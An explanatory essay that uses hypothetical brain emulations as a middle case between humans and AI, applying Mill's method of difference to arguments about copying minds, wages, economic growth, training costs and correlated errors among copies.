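# Brain Emulations as a Controlled Comparison Between Humans and AI

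## What is a brain emulation, and why compare AI with one?

A brain emulation is a hypothetical computer program that reproduces a particular person's brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. It is also called an "upload", "em" or "digital person", and the idea belongs partly to neuroscience and partly to speculation about the future economy. An emulation is useful to compare with both humans and artificial intelligence (AI) because it would be a human mind running as software, and so would resemble each in some respects.

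Arguments about advanced AI usually start by comparing it with people. People imagine a flood of new employees when they ask what AI will do to wages, extra researchers when they ask how far it could speed up science, and rebels when they fear it will seize power. They also compare AI with slaves, and not only in moral arguments. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) likened having loyal human-level AIs to owning a hundred slaves, each as skilled as their owner, and concluded that the owner would have hardly any reason to work except for pleasure.

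A critic can reply that AI is not much like a slave. A slave eats, sleeps, resents the owner and took many years to grow up. An AI system does none of this, and a company trained it on data, can run thousands of instances of it and can replace it overnight. Each of these is a disanalogy, meaning a difference that can weaken an argument from one thing to another. But the critic has raised several at once, and it's hard to tell which, if any, weaken the conclusion. Perhaps the owner's life of leisure depends only on the workers being cheap and obedient, in which case the other differences don't matter. Adding an emulation to the comparison lets the two sides consider the differences a few at a time.

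### Moving a mind without understanding it

Programmers sometimes "port" a program, which means making it run on a kind of machine it wasn't written for. They need to understand the language it was written in, but not why the program works. Hanson's picture of an upload applies this to the brain. Suppose scientists learn rules for how each small piece of a brain changes in response to its neighbours. A piece could be a synapse (the junction between two nerve cells), a whole cell or a cluster of cells. They then take a real brain apart, record every piece, its state and its connections, and run the whole collection on a computer. If the rules are good enough, the computer responds to an input in the same sort of way as the original brain would, and nobody on the project needs to know how that brain produces a joke or a legal opinion. Writing a mind from scratch, which is how Hanson described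 AI, would require that knowledge.

This ignorance helps the comparison, because engineers who don't understand a mind can't do much to redesign it. Hanson drew a similar inference about people in general. If the brain stays poorly understood, he argued, people will keep the same sort of motives and abilities, whatever external gadgets they add. An emulation whose owner could rewrite its motives at will would be more like AI, and people could no longer learn much from it about a human mind in a computer.

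*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes simulating a system from emulating it. A simulation matches the system's outputs by any means, while an emulation has to match them through the same internal chain of causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could write in the diarist's style and repeat her opinions, but if a user asked about a childhood memory that she never wrote down, it would probably make one up. An emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay on a disputed claim from 2026, draws the same distinction: a laptop program that recreates the logic of an old Nintendo console will run any game as the console did, whereas a weather model drifts away from the real weather after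 some days.

This is the property that matters for a thought experiment, because the interesting questions put the emulated person in situations no human has been in, such as sharing a room with a thousand copies of herself. A program that had only learned to sound like her would have no basis for reproducing her response.

Building an emulation takes two main steps. The first is scanning, which destroys the brain with present methods. Technicians preserve the dead tissue with chemicals, cut it into slices that are often tens of nanometres thick, and photograph every slice with an electron microscope. Software lines up the images and traces each neuron (nerve cell) from slice to slice, and people then correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images of a whole human brain at a resolution of ten nanometres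 would take up at least two zettabytes, enough to fill two billion one-terabyte drives. The map would still lack most of the brain's chemistry, because electron microscopes show the shapes of cells but very little about the molecules that pass signals between them.

Modelling turns the map into a running simulation. A digital neuron is a formula that takes in signals and gives out a response. Simple versions add up their inputs and fire when the total crosses a threshold, while detailed ones track the individual channels in the cell's membrane. Both kinds need numbers filled in, such as how quickly the cell recovers or how strongly one cell drives the next. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains that a connectome gives the number of connections between two neurons but not their strength or delay, or the electrical properties of the cells.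 Modellers guess these values, borrow them from the literature or adjust them until the model matches recordings from living animals. The model must also rewire itself as it runs, because otherwise an emulated person would learn nothing new after the scan. Max Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, lists this ability among the requirements for any viable emulation.

### What a mind gains by becoming software

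Suppose both steps succeed and the person on the computer is a tax accountant. She now has several features that no accountant had before.

The most important is copyability, the ability to make a second, fully trained instance of a mind. Hanson observed that copies of an upload need no childhood or professional training and can start work immediately. Copying the accountant would produce two, with the same memories up to that moment and different ones afterwards. Her serial speed, or how fast she thinks compared with an ordinary human, can also change. This is different from having more minds. A hundred accountants can finish a hundred tax returns in the time one takes to finish one. A hundred readers can't get through one long novel in a hundredth of the time, but a single reader at a hundred times human speed can. Running cost is the price of the hardware time needed for one hour of a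 mind's thinking at human speed. It partly replaces an ordinary worker's food and rent. Estimates vary widely because it depends on computer prices and on how much biological detail the program turns out to need. The computer's owner could also save the accountant's state and restart her from it later, as Hanson foresaw when he wrote of backups.

All of these software features apply to AI systems too. Side by side, the three cases look like this:

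| | Human | Brain emulation | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind | Human | Human | Nonhuman |
| Origin | Birth, upbringing, schooling | Scan of one person's brain | Training by a developer |
| Copyable | No | Yes, with skills intact | Yes, with skills intact |
| Speed | Biology sets it | Hardware and software set it | Hardware and software set it |
| Cost of an hour's thinking | Living costs or wages | Hardware time | Hardware time |

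An emulation is a middle case between humans and AI because it has a human mind and the software features of an AI. Comparing it with a human shows the effect of the software features, and comparing it with an AI shows the effect of a nonhuman mind. This is a version of John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which attributes a change in outcome to the one thing that changed. For example, Hanson argued that copying uploads would push wages down towards the least that any copy would accept. If he was right, a nonhuman mind isn't needed for that result. A critic who rejects comparing AI with employees because AI has no human psychology is then relying on a difference that doesn't matter to this conclusion.

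The "origin" row is harder to interpret. An emulation has a childhood only through the person whose brain was scanned, while an AI system comes from training that a company designed for its own purposes. So if an AI and an emulation would behave differently, the cause might be the AI's alien kind of mind or the way the company shaped it, and we can't tell which from the table alone.

### How far the technology has got

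Nobody has a working emulation of even the smallest target, the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. Biologists published a map of its wiring in 1986, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that models combining this wiring with a simulated body now reproduce some basic behaviours. One obstacle is a lack of data. According to Schons, the best recordings last only a few minutes and capture about half of the neurons in immobilised worms. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, Davy Deng, a doctoral student who works on the problem, takes the long failure to emulate the worm as evidence that a wiring diagram doesn't contain enough information to simulate a brain.

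Most of the recent progress has come from work on the fruit fly. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium completed a connectome of an adult fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons. Januszewski and Jain (2026) announced a larger one in September 2026, in *A connectomics milestone*. It covers a male fly's brain and the nerve cord that links it to the body, and has more than 166,000 neurons, according to their *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map*. Philip Shiu and colleagues also built a running model of the whole FlyWire brain. It gives every neuron the same settings and scales every connection by one constant, which the team found by trial and error. Although the model is crude, when the researchers switched on its sugar-tasting neurons, activity spread through the network and produced a feeding response that roughly matched recordings from real flies. Schons notes that most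 of the virtual brain was silent during the test, and that the model doesn't fly, learn or court.

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems connected this model to a simulated fly body, and its chief executive announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. The company's own technical post, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), described the fly as a work in progress. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* explains what was wrong with the announcement. The brain model issued a few general commands, such as go forward, turn or groom, and controllers that other researchers had already trained moved the legs. Replacing the brain model with a short script containing one rule for dust and one for sugar would have produced much the same video. *The digital sphinx* describes an experiment in which researchers attached a model built on a worm's connectome to a fly's body and trained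 the link between them until the body walked like a fly. Lifelike movement in a narrow test is therefore poor evidence of a faithful copy. After the release of the male fly's map set off a wave of similar demonstrations, Mineault wrote that "we have not uploaded flies".

There is no emulation of a mouse or a human. The largest dense map of mouse brain covers a cubic millimetre, with about 120,000 of the brain's roughly 70 million neurons. The McGovern Institute's page estimates that mapping the rest will take another 10 to 15 years, while Schons thinks recent advances could allow a full map in about five years for $100 million. In 2024 a team at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, on 14,000 graphics processors. The model ran at 1/120 of real speed, so simulating five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours. The team had inferred the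 wiring from a coarse MRI scan and gave each neuron five to ten times too few connections, so the simulation tested computing capacity and did not reproduce anyone's mind. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a newer plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will spend five years collecting. Whether that would be an emulation or a very good simulation depends on how much of the brain's internal machinery the model captures, and training on data doesn't guarantee that it captures any.

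### Why a machine that does not exist can still be useful

Progress on emulating the worm matters a great deal to someone forecasting emulations, but much less to someone using them to think about AI, who is asking what would follow if a human mind could do these things. Both parts of this scenario are familiar. Economists and psychologists know a good deal about how people respond to low pay, competition and confinement, and everybody knows what happens when a file is copied. Hanson found the scenario attractive for this reason. Most of the distant future seemed unclear to him, but this part seemed to have clear implications.

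The comparison makes the large assumption that the emulation works. Hanson expected models that were not quite good enough to get details wrong, such as the hormonal control of emotion, and to go mad or attempt suicide. An argument that gives the emulation ordinary human psychology assumes that such failures don't occur. It therefore can't be used to predict what the first real emulations would be like, which would be a serious fault if it were a forecast.

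It would be a deeper problem if a brain could not run on a computer even in principle. Hanson thought it could because the physics of a brain is finite and local, and small disturbances don't upset its overall state, so a good enough model ought to exist even if it is hard to find. In his *Digital People FAQ* on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky grants that such minds "certainly aren't possible today" and may turn out to be impossible, though he knows of no current reason to think they are.

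The idea began as a forecast in a 1994 essay by Hanson, who supposed that AI would prove so hard that computers powerful enough to run a brain would arrive before anyone could program a mind. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a technical roadmap for whole brain emulation, and Zanichelli and colleagues still use its distinction between simulation and emulation. Around 2010 Carl Shulman and Anna Salamon brought emulations into the debate about AI safety. In 2021 Karnofsky, writing about "digital people", thought the order might be reversed, with advanced AI coming first and then speeding up the science that makes emulation possible. He also thought that, whichever came first, considering digital people helps form intuitions about how productive and powerful advanced AI could be.

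## How does a controlled comparison work when one case is imaginary?

The argument from emulations has the form of a controlled experiment. In *A System of Logic*, Mill described several methods for finding causes, and he thought that only the method of difference could establish a cause with certainty from direct experience. The method compares a case in which something happens with a case in which it doesn't. If the cases differ in only one circumstance, which is present only where the thing happened, that circumstance is the cause or an indispensable part of the cause. People often reason this way. When a healthy man is shot through the heart and dies, they blame the bullet, because nothing else about him had changed.

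In Mill's laboratory example, an experimenter takes a bird from its cage and immediately plunges it into carbonic acid gas (carbon dioxide), and the bird suffocates. The bird was breathing normally a moment earlier and nothing else had time to go wrong, so the gas must be responsible. Mill's one doubt about such experiments was that the means of making the change might have produced the effect. For example, rough handling can also kill a bird. The experimenter could settle this by plunging another bird into ordinary air in the same way.

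The method assumes that two cases differ in only one respect, apart from differences known to be irrelevant, and that someone observes what happens in both. Experimenters can usually arrange this, but such cases seldom occur naturally, and Mill thought it hopeless to look for them in politics. To test whether protective tariffs make a country rich, an economist would need two nations with the same resources, people, habits and laws, except that only one had tariffs. Mill called this idea "manifestly absurd". Nations don't adopt tariffs at random, and two that agreed in everything else would agree about tariffs too. If they disagree, some difference in their interests or opinions made them disagree, and that difference could also affect their wealth.

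Imagining the second case avoids this problem. Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, argued that researchers who can't run experiments have only two ways to test a claim about causes. One of his examples is the claim that the Soviet Union's foreign policy was explained more by its position among the great powers than by its domestic politics. Researchers can look at other real states in similar and different positions, or they can imagine a Russia with another government and ask whether it would have made the same choices. They can observe what the real states did, but can't be sure that those states are alike in other ways. If they imagine another Russia, they can stipulate that everything else is the same, but they have to work out what it would have done. People who reason from emulations face the same tradeoff.

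### Two steps from a human to an AI

A human and an AI differ in too many ways for a direct comparison to serve Mill's purposes. Putting an emulation between them divides these differences into two groups.

An emulation of the tax accountant has the same mind as she does, plus the software features. An AI shares those features with the emulation but has a different mind and a different origin.

Each step still changes several things at once, so neither meets Mill's standard. Mill described the same difficulty with Iceland spar, a crystal that splits a ray of light in two. The method of difference couldn't identify which of the crystal's properties was responsible, because no other substance resembles it in every property but one. Imaginary things are easier to vary. Someone who suspects that an argument's conclusion depends only on copying can imagine an emulation that thinks at human speed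 and costs as much per hour as a human employee, but that its owner can copy at will. If the conclusion still follows, it didn't depend on speed or low cost. The step from emulation to AI is harder to divide this way, because it isn't clear what it would mean to give the accountant a nonhuman mind one property at a time.

### Sorting a conclusion

To use the three cases, a reasoner takes a claim about AI and judges whether it would hold in each. If it fails for ordinary humans but holds for emulations, the software features are enough to produce the outcome in a human mind. If it fails for emulations but holds for AI, the nonhuman mind or its training matters, since emulations already have the software features. A claim that holds in all three cases depends on neither the software features nor a nonhuman mind, so the fact that AI isn't like a person is no objection to it. Some claims hold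 for humans and emulations but fail for AI. For example, the claim that a worker will want to spend some of her pay on herself assumes that the worker has human desires.

A good test is Hanson's prediction that pay for some kind of work will fall to roughly the cost of keeping a worker running. The first case is ordinary humans. If demand for accountants rises, their fees go up, but people don't have more children in response. Even if they did, the new workers would take decades to arrive. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, a survey of ways a mind on a computer might outdo a human one, notes that a child takes nine months to gestate and then two or three decades to become productive. In the United States, the first 18 years cost between $216,000 and $252,000 on average. An accountant's fees can therefore stay far above her living costs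 for her whole career, so over that period the prediction fails.

The emulated accountant's owner can copy her about as quickly as a computer copies a file, and the only cost is the hardware to run the copy. As long as a copy earns more per hour than that hardware costs, someone profits by making another. Each new copy competes for the same clients and lowers the fee slightly, until the fee equals the cost of the hardware. So the claim holds for emulations if hardware is for sale, the law allows copying, and at least one skilled accountant is willing to work on those terms.

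The same steps apply to an AI that can do accounts, because its owner can copy it too. The fee might end up lower than with emulations. Sotala points out that AI designers can use any algorithm that works, while an emulation has to reproduce the brain's, so an AI might need much less computing. But the fee would fall for the same reason, and the condition about willingness is probably easier to meet. So, by the rule, the software features are enough to bring the fee down.

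The rule can also show that one claim is really two. AI workers are often praised for never getting tired, as humans do. Whether this is also true of emulations depends on what the claim means. Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on her joint work with Shulman, describes saving a copy of a person at a moment of peak productivity and restarting from it whenever the running copy begins to tire. An employer who did this would get work of the same quality all day, so if the claim is about output, which matters for profits, the software features are enough. But every copy still gets tired before the restart. If the claim is that no worker ever feels tired, which matters for the workers' welfare, it fails for emulations. It may hold for AI, since, as Sotala notes, a designer may have no need to build boredom in.

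Neither kind of result proves that a feature is necessary, because the same effect can have different causes, which Mill called the plurality of causes. Copying could push wages down to subsistence, but so could a huge supply of desperate people. Similarly, sunlight, friction, electricity and chemical reactions all produce heat, so finding that friction produced it in one instance doesn't rule out the others elsewhere. The method of difference establishes only that the added circumstance was the cause, or an indispensable part of it, in the instance studied.

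If wages fall with both emulations and AI, having a nonhuman mind may still contribute to the fall in the AI case. Mill made this point about tariffs when he warned that we can't conclude a factor does nothing just because the outcome sometimes occurs without it. An AI might depress wages both through copying and through some aptitude that no human has. The AI case also needs its own analysis even once we know the result for emulations, because copying may affect a human mind differently from another kind of mind, and the effects of copying and of having a nonhuman mind may not simply add up.

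### Which features an emulation would have

To apply the rule, we need to know which features belong to which step. Salamon lists four mechanisms by which human-level AI could bring faster change than earlier technologies. Its owners could copy it onto all the available hardware. They could run it faster as faster hardware appeared. Many copies of one mind would coordinate more easily than many strangers do. And an AI as good at AI research as its makers could improve itself, then use its improved abilities to improve itself further, a process called recursive self-improvement.

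Sotala's inventory is longer and has four groups: advantages in hardware, in self-improvement and in co-operation, and freedom from human handicaps such as biased reasoning. He argues that thinking faster and making copies mainly require enough hardware, while nearly all the rest depend on how easily someone can understand and modify the mind. An emulation's makers port a mind without understanding it, so the emulation gets the advantages that come with hardware, but it is doubtful at best that it gets the others.

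| Feature | Does an emulation share it with AI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Yes | Copying the program copies the skills |
| Serial speed | Yes | Faster hardware can run the same program faster |
| Saving and restarting | Yes | The owner can store the program's whole state |
| More parallel computing power | Doubtful | It can run more copies, but giving one mind a bigger working memory means altering the brain |
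| Co-operation among copies | Doubtful | Copies start with the same values, but each may still look after itself |
| Better communication | Doubtful | Copies share concepts, but exchanging thoughts directly means altering the brain |
| Control over motivation | Doubtful | Restarting keeps a mood fresh, but changing goals requires understanding them |
| Self-improvement | Doubtful | Trial and error on copies might work, but redesign would be hard |
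| New mental modules | No, at first | Nobody has design documents for the brain |
| Moving one skill between minds | No, at first | A skill in a brain may not be a separate part |
| Freedom from human biases | No, at first | The scan copies the biases too |

A mental module is a part of a mind that handles one kind of information, like the parts of the brain that recognise faces. Sotala gives the example of a "codic cortex", suggested by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, that would model computer code the way the human visual cortex models the world, whereas an emulated programmer would still have to read the code as a human does.

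Co-operation among emulations is doubtful because humans are selfish. Sotala draws on the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that large groups often fail to achieve even goals that all their members share, since each member can leave the work to the rest. A designer might build AIs without self-interest, but emulations would inherit it from humans, and Sotala thinks they might co-operate no better than people do now. But he also reports Shulman's suggestion that a copy might accept deletion as long as other copies of her survived, and a group with that attitude could act almost as one organism. Whether real people would come to feel this way depends on human psychology, which we know something about, and that is an advantage of asking the question about emulations.

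Self-improvement is doubtful for a different reason. Salamon compares the brain to "spaghetti code", a term for a program so tangled that it's hard to change one part without disturbing the others. She adds that evolution improved brains by trying variations and that researchers could do the same. Sotala suggests they could make thousands or even millions of copies, alter each one slightly, test them for a long time and delete those that hadn't improved. An emulation might therefore improve itself without anybody understanding how.

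Salamon warns that once people start editing emulated brains, the brains "can become inhuman fast". An emulation that has gone through a hundred rounds of editing no longer has a human mind, so it can't represent one in the comparison. The comparison goes from human to emulation, then from emulation to AI. To keep these steps separate, the emulation has to be unedited, or nearly so. Anything a mind gains from deep redesign then belongs to the second step.

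In 2012, Sotala had in mind an AI that could be built to be easy to understand and modify, perhaps with access to its own design documents. Today's large models are produced by training, and their developers can't simply read how they work from the billions of numbers inside them. Developers can still retrain a model far more freely than anyone could retrain a person, so models do differ from emulations, but less than the table suggests. The difference in biases is also smaller than the table suggests, because a model trained on human writing can pick up some human biases.

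### What is lost when nobody sees the outcome

A real experiment can prove the experimenter wrong because it contains every cause, including those she never thought of, whereas an imaginary case contains only the causes that somebody remembered to put in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996) illustrates the danger with the Roman poet Lucretius, who imagined throwing a spear at the edge of the universe. If the spear flies through, that wasn't the edge, and if it bounces off, something beyond the edge must have stopped it. Lucretius concluded that space is infinite. Although his argument looks airtight, it overlooks a possibility that mathematicians later learned to describe, a space that is finite but has no edge, as a circle has no end. Somebody reasoning about a million copies of an accountant could overlook a possibility just as easily, and no one can currently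 build the copies to check.

Real experimenters can also repeat a trial and count the results. Sekhon (2004), in *Quality Meets Quantity*, criticised Mill's methods in the social sciences because they consider only deterministic relationships, in which the cause always brings about the effect. People behave less regularly, so one emulated accountant might accept a tiny wage while another refused. This hardly matters for the wage argument, because one willing accountant is enough to copy. It matters much more for the claim that emulations would rebel against their owners, because we would want to know how probable rebellion is, and an imaginary case supplies no frequencies from which to estimate that.

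Inferring the outcome at least lets readers inspect the reasoning. The bird experiment shows that the gas kills, but not how. The conclusion about wages follows from a short list of premises about copying, hardware prices and competition, and anyone can check that none of them concerns the kind of mind being copied. Used this way, the comparison tests which premises an argument needs. It gives no independent evidence that the premises are true, and an economist who rejects the premise about competition will reject the conclusion for emulations and AI alike. Fearon advised researchers who use imaginary cases to make their arguments as explicit and defensible as possible. That advice applies even more strongly here, because a historian can at least consult the records of the real Russia.

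### Seawright's objection to controlled comparison

Political scientists have long used Mill's methods to compare small numbers of real cases, but many have lost confidence in them. Seawright (2018), in *Beyond Mill*, explains the problem. The causal effect of a treatment (the circumstance under study) on case 1 is Y₁,T − Y₁,C, where Y₁,T is the outcome with the treatment and Y₁,C the outcome without it. Only one of these outcomes ever happens, so the researcher uses a second case that went without the treatment and calculates Y₁,T − Y₂,C. This equals the causal effect only if Y₂,C = Y₁,C, meaning that the two cases would have had the same outcome if neither had received the treatment.

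Seawright considers four assumptions that could justify a controlled comparison. The first is that individual differences balance out, which may happen in a large group but can't with a single case. The second is that the peculiarities of a single case happen to cancel each other, though there's no particular reason why they should. The third is that the differences are too small to matter. The fourth is that there are no relevant differences at all, which chemists can more or less arrange with their samples but social scientists can't.

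Seawright's example is two conservative American billionaires, David Koch and John Menard Jr. The public heard much more about Koch's political views than about Menard's, possibly because Menard owns a chain of home improvement stores and could lose customers over politics, while Koch's businesses sold mostly to other companies. But Koch came from a successful business family, lived in Manhattan and gave money to museums, whereas Menard had middle-class parents, stayed in Wisconsin and sponsored a racing team. Any of these differences could be a confound, something that varies along with the suspected cause and might explain the outcome instead. Seawright then imagines identical twins who live in the same building and differ mainly in the sort of business they own. Even they would have slightly different friends and information. A researcher who dismisses these differences as too small to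 matter has assumed that the type of business has a large effect, which is what she was trying to find out.

The step from human to emulation avoids most of this. It compares the accountant with herself, which is better than comparing her with a twin and matches Seawright's definition of a causal effect. But Y₁,T, the outcome with the software features, is a prediction, and moving her onto a computer might change more than intended.

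His objection is much stronger against the step from emulation to AI. An AI is a separate case rather than the accountant with one thing altered, and it differs from her in far more ways than Menard differs from Koch. If the emulation and the AI get different verdicts, the rule attributes this to the nonhuman mind or its training, a label that covers every difference between them. To single out one difference, such as the AI's strange goals, a reasoner has to assume that the others don't matter, and a reader who doubts that assumption has no reason to be persuaded.

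Seawright still wants researchers to compare cases, but for purposes other than proving causes. Comparisons sharpen concepts, as the emulation did for the claim about tiredness. They also help to establish how widely a mechanism operates. For example, the mechanism that drives the accountant's fee down works for anything an owner can copy and put to work, but not for people. Finally, comparisons help to build theories of moderation, which explain why the same cause has different effects in different settings. Seawright cites Ruth Berins Collier and David Collier's study of eight Latin American countries that brought labour unions into the legal political system. The consequences for parties and governments differed greatly depending on how each country did it.

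Copying may work like this too. Sotala observes that copies competing with each other for work would each be poor but would together control a great deal of wealth, which they could use only if they co-operated. Copies of a selfish person might stay poor, while copies of a mind with no self-interest might pool their earnings and become very powerful.

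## What changes when a human mind can be copied?

The argument that an accountant's fee would fall to the cost of her hardware relied on copying, but the owner of an emulated accountant could also speed her up, restart her and run her without food or rent. In *The Duplicator*, Karnofsky considers copying alone, without computers. He imagines a machine, borrowed from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes*, that instantly copies whoever steps into it. Each copy is an adult with the original's memories and skills, and people can make as many as they can pay for. The copies still eat, sleep, grow old and think at the usual speed.

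In Karnofsky's version, people can also copy themselves as they were at an earlier date, much as an owner could restart an emulation from a saved state. His argument about economic growth doesn't use this feature, so it tests the effect of copying almost in isolation.

### Copying people and economic growth

Economists usually explain an economy's output by its labour, its capital (machines, energy and nearly everything else except labour) and its productivity, meaning how much it makes from a given amount of labour and capital. People do the work and also have the ideas that raise productivity. Karnofsky describes a loop in which ideas raise output, the extra output supports more people, and more people have more ideas, so each round goes faster than the last.

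He thinks this loop ran for most of history, when families with more food had more children. Growth models that include it predict accelerating growth, and in his view they fit the last 5,000 years reasonably well, though he notes this is disputed. During the demographic transition, richer families began to have fewer children. New ideas still made people richer but no longer increased the population, and growth settled at a roughly constant rate. The Duplicator would let greater resources increase the population again, because a copy doesn't take 20 years to raise.

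In Karnofsky's example, a hundred people produce 100 units of goods a year, can make one copy of a person for every 10 units, and have five new ideas a year, which raise productivity by 5%. In the second year, 110 people produce 1.05 units each, or 115.5 in all. If the number of ideas grows in proportion to the population, about 300 people produce about 600 units in the tenth year, and about 3,300 people produce more than 56,000 in the seventeenth. Without copying, the original hundred would still have five ideas a year and would produce only 218 units in the seventeenth year.

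The arithmetic assumes that each idea is as easy to find as the last. Karnofsky concedes that ideas may get harder to find, in which case progress speeds up only if the population grows faster than the difficulty. He also accepts that the loop would end when people ran short of a resource such as energy or atoms, but he thinks the economy could double every year or month before then, instead of every few decades.

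The claim that more output would lead to more people is easier to doubt, because it depends on what people want. Many families could afford more children than they have, and they might not want copies of themselves either. Hanson thought it hard to predict whether people would value copies more or less than they now value children. His argument about wages avoids this problem because it requires only that a few people agree to be copied.

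### Hanson's contract lawyer

Hanson imagines an emulated contract lawyer who doesn't care whether there are more people like her. Somebody offers to pay for a copy. The original would keep her job, spouse and paintings, and the copy would start from scratch. Hanson supposes she would agree if she thought the copy's life would be worth living, which depends on whether the copy could earn enough for some minimum standard of living. If wages are high, the copy could even start with a loan for her own hardware and pay it off.

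An example with invented numbers shows how this sets the wage. Suppose 1,000 contract lawyers each earn $200,000 a year, and clients spend the same total of $200 million a year on contracts whatever the fee. The lawyer thinks a copy could live tolerably on $40,000 a year, including electricity and repairs. Repaying the hardware loan takes another $30,000 a year, so she agrees to a copy whenever she expects it to earn more than $70,000 a year.

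Suppose a lawyer agrees to be copied as long as the new copy would earn at least $70,000. The first copy would earn almost $200,000. After a thousand copies there are 2,000 lawyers earning $100,000 each, still $30,000 above her minimum. Copying stops at about 2,857 lawyers, when each earns about $70,000 and one more would push the wage below that minimum.

The other lawyers cannot prevent this. If 600 of the original thousand won't work for $70,000 and leave, copies fill their places too, and the profession ends up with 400 of its original members and 2,457 copies of one of them. Hanson also expected more lawyers in total, with many of the old ones out of work and one person's copies making up a large share of the trade. Among the lawyers' minimums, only the lowest affects the wage, so a colleague who could live on $25,000 would bring it down to $55,000. Copying would therefore select for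 people who put up with hard lives.

One willing lawyer might not be enough to push the wage down to its minimum if her copies agreed to limit their numbers. Hanson specifies in a footnote that there must be enough willing people that they can't conspire to keep wages up. If the copies in the example agreed to stop at 2,000 lawyers, each would earn $100,000. But an investor could profit by lending to any one of them for another copy, and since each is as willing as the original was, any of them might break the agreement. Hanson thought some families of copies would centralise decisions about copying for this reason. A family that managed it could keep the wage well above its minimum.

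Wages can fall without making the economy poorer. The 2,457 copies pay their lenders about $74 million a year, more than a third of what clients spend on contracts. Hanson argued that total wealth would rise and that displaced workers who owned a share of such loans could be better off overall, though he admitted that many people might not diversify their savings in time. He also expected the change to take a while, because people learn most jobs by watching and working with colleagues.

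None of this requires a computer. If the lawyer used the Duplicator, the loan would pay for the machine and the $40,000 would have to cover food and a home. Her minimum would probably be higher, but the wage would still fall to it.

### Paying for one education

Hanson's lawyer was trained before being copied. When a mind still has to learn a skill, the prospect of copying it can justify spending more on the training. Suppose a legal education costs $500,000. An ordinary lawyer has to recover that from one career, but 2,457 copies could split it for about $200 each. It could even make sense to spend $50 million training one student, with the best teachers in every subject and years of supervised practice, since that would come to about $20,000 per copy.

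AI developers already train a model once and run many copies of it. Epoch AI's *Train Once, Deploy Many* notes that companies commonly train a leading model on tens of thousands of specialised chips, while each running instance needs only a few dozen. It argues that this gives AI a source of increasing returns "unattainable with human workers". In its simplest model, output is proportional to I × T^c, where I is the computing power that runs the copies, T is the computing power spent on training, and c measures how far extra training can substitute for extra running. Epoch AI had earlier estimated c at around 1, with a lot of uncertainty. If c is 1, doubling both I and T quadruples output, because there are twice as many copies and each does twice as much.

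Copied humans would have increasing returns too. Twice as many copies of the lawyer could draft twice as many contracts, and if doubling the spending on her education made each copy 10% more productive, doubling both would multiply output by 2.2. The gain is smaller than for AI because a person can absorb only so much teaching. Copyability creates the increasing returns, but their size depends on how much a mind gains from extra training. Epoch AI's figure also has limits, since its model ignores falling prices and the tradeoff between training and running an AI usually holds over only a few factors of ten.

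If competition drives the fee down to what each copy needs to live, as Hanson predicts, nothing is left to repay the $50 million spent on training. Hanson expected training to work like software, which companies sell for more than the cost of making another copy to recover the cost of writing it. In the example, an extra $2,000 or so a year from each copy for ten years would cover the bill, before interest. But rivals who could copy the trained lawyer would charge less, so her fee stays a little above her minimum only if her family or the law controls the copying.

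### A thousand second opinions

Copies of a lawyer can draft a thousand contracts at once, but they are less useful for checking one another's work. The usual argument for asking several experts is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes its simplest form, in which people choose between two options by majority vote. If each person is right more often than not and they judge independently, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows and approaches certainty.

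Suppose each lawyer is right 70% of the time about whether a contract is valid. The majority view of three independent lawyers is then right about 78% of the time, because all three are right 34.3% of the time (0.7³) and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time (3 × 0.7² × 0.3).

Copies of a lawyer share her misunderstandings. If one contract in five contains a clause that her training taught her to misread, she might be right about only 10% of those contracts and about 85% of the rest, which makes her 70% accurate overall. Her copies would make occasional slips independently, but they would all misread that clause.

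| Number voting | Independent lawyers | Copies of one lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 76% |
| 9 | 90% | 80% |
| 1,001 | Over 99.99% | 80% |

Voting removes the random slips but not the shared mistake. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that as the number of voters grows, the chance that the majority is wrong approaches the probability of a case where each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. In the example, that probability is one in five. If the clause had only confused the lawyer, leaving her right 55% of the time, the majority of a thousand copies would nearly always be right.

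The same work roughly estimates how many independent voters a group is equivalent to as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)γ), where n is the number of voters and γ is the correlation between their errors. For the lawyer's copies, γ is 0.43, so 1,001 of them are equivalent to about 2.3 independent lawyers.

Real people's errors follow a similar pattern, although no one has copied a person and the nearest evidence comes from asking one person repeatedly. In *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018) analysed about 1.2 million guesses from visitors to Dutch casinos, who were competing for a €100,000 prize by estimating the number of objects in a giant champagne glass. Averaging one person's guesses improved accuracy a little. But they estimated that averaging even an unlimited number of guesses from one person would be only as accurate as averaging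 single guesses from about 1.6 to 2.1 different people, because each person had a persistent bias that repeating the question couldn't remove.

Time between the guesses helped, lowering their correlation from above 0.8 when people made both at once to about 0.5 when they made them several weeks apart. Copies who spent years in different jobs would presumably diverge further. Karnofsky imagines copies of the biologist Jennifer Doudna taking up physics, chemistry and computer science, and those copies might give her useful second opinions. But an employer who wants a thousand interchangeable contract lawyers would have little reason to let them diverge.

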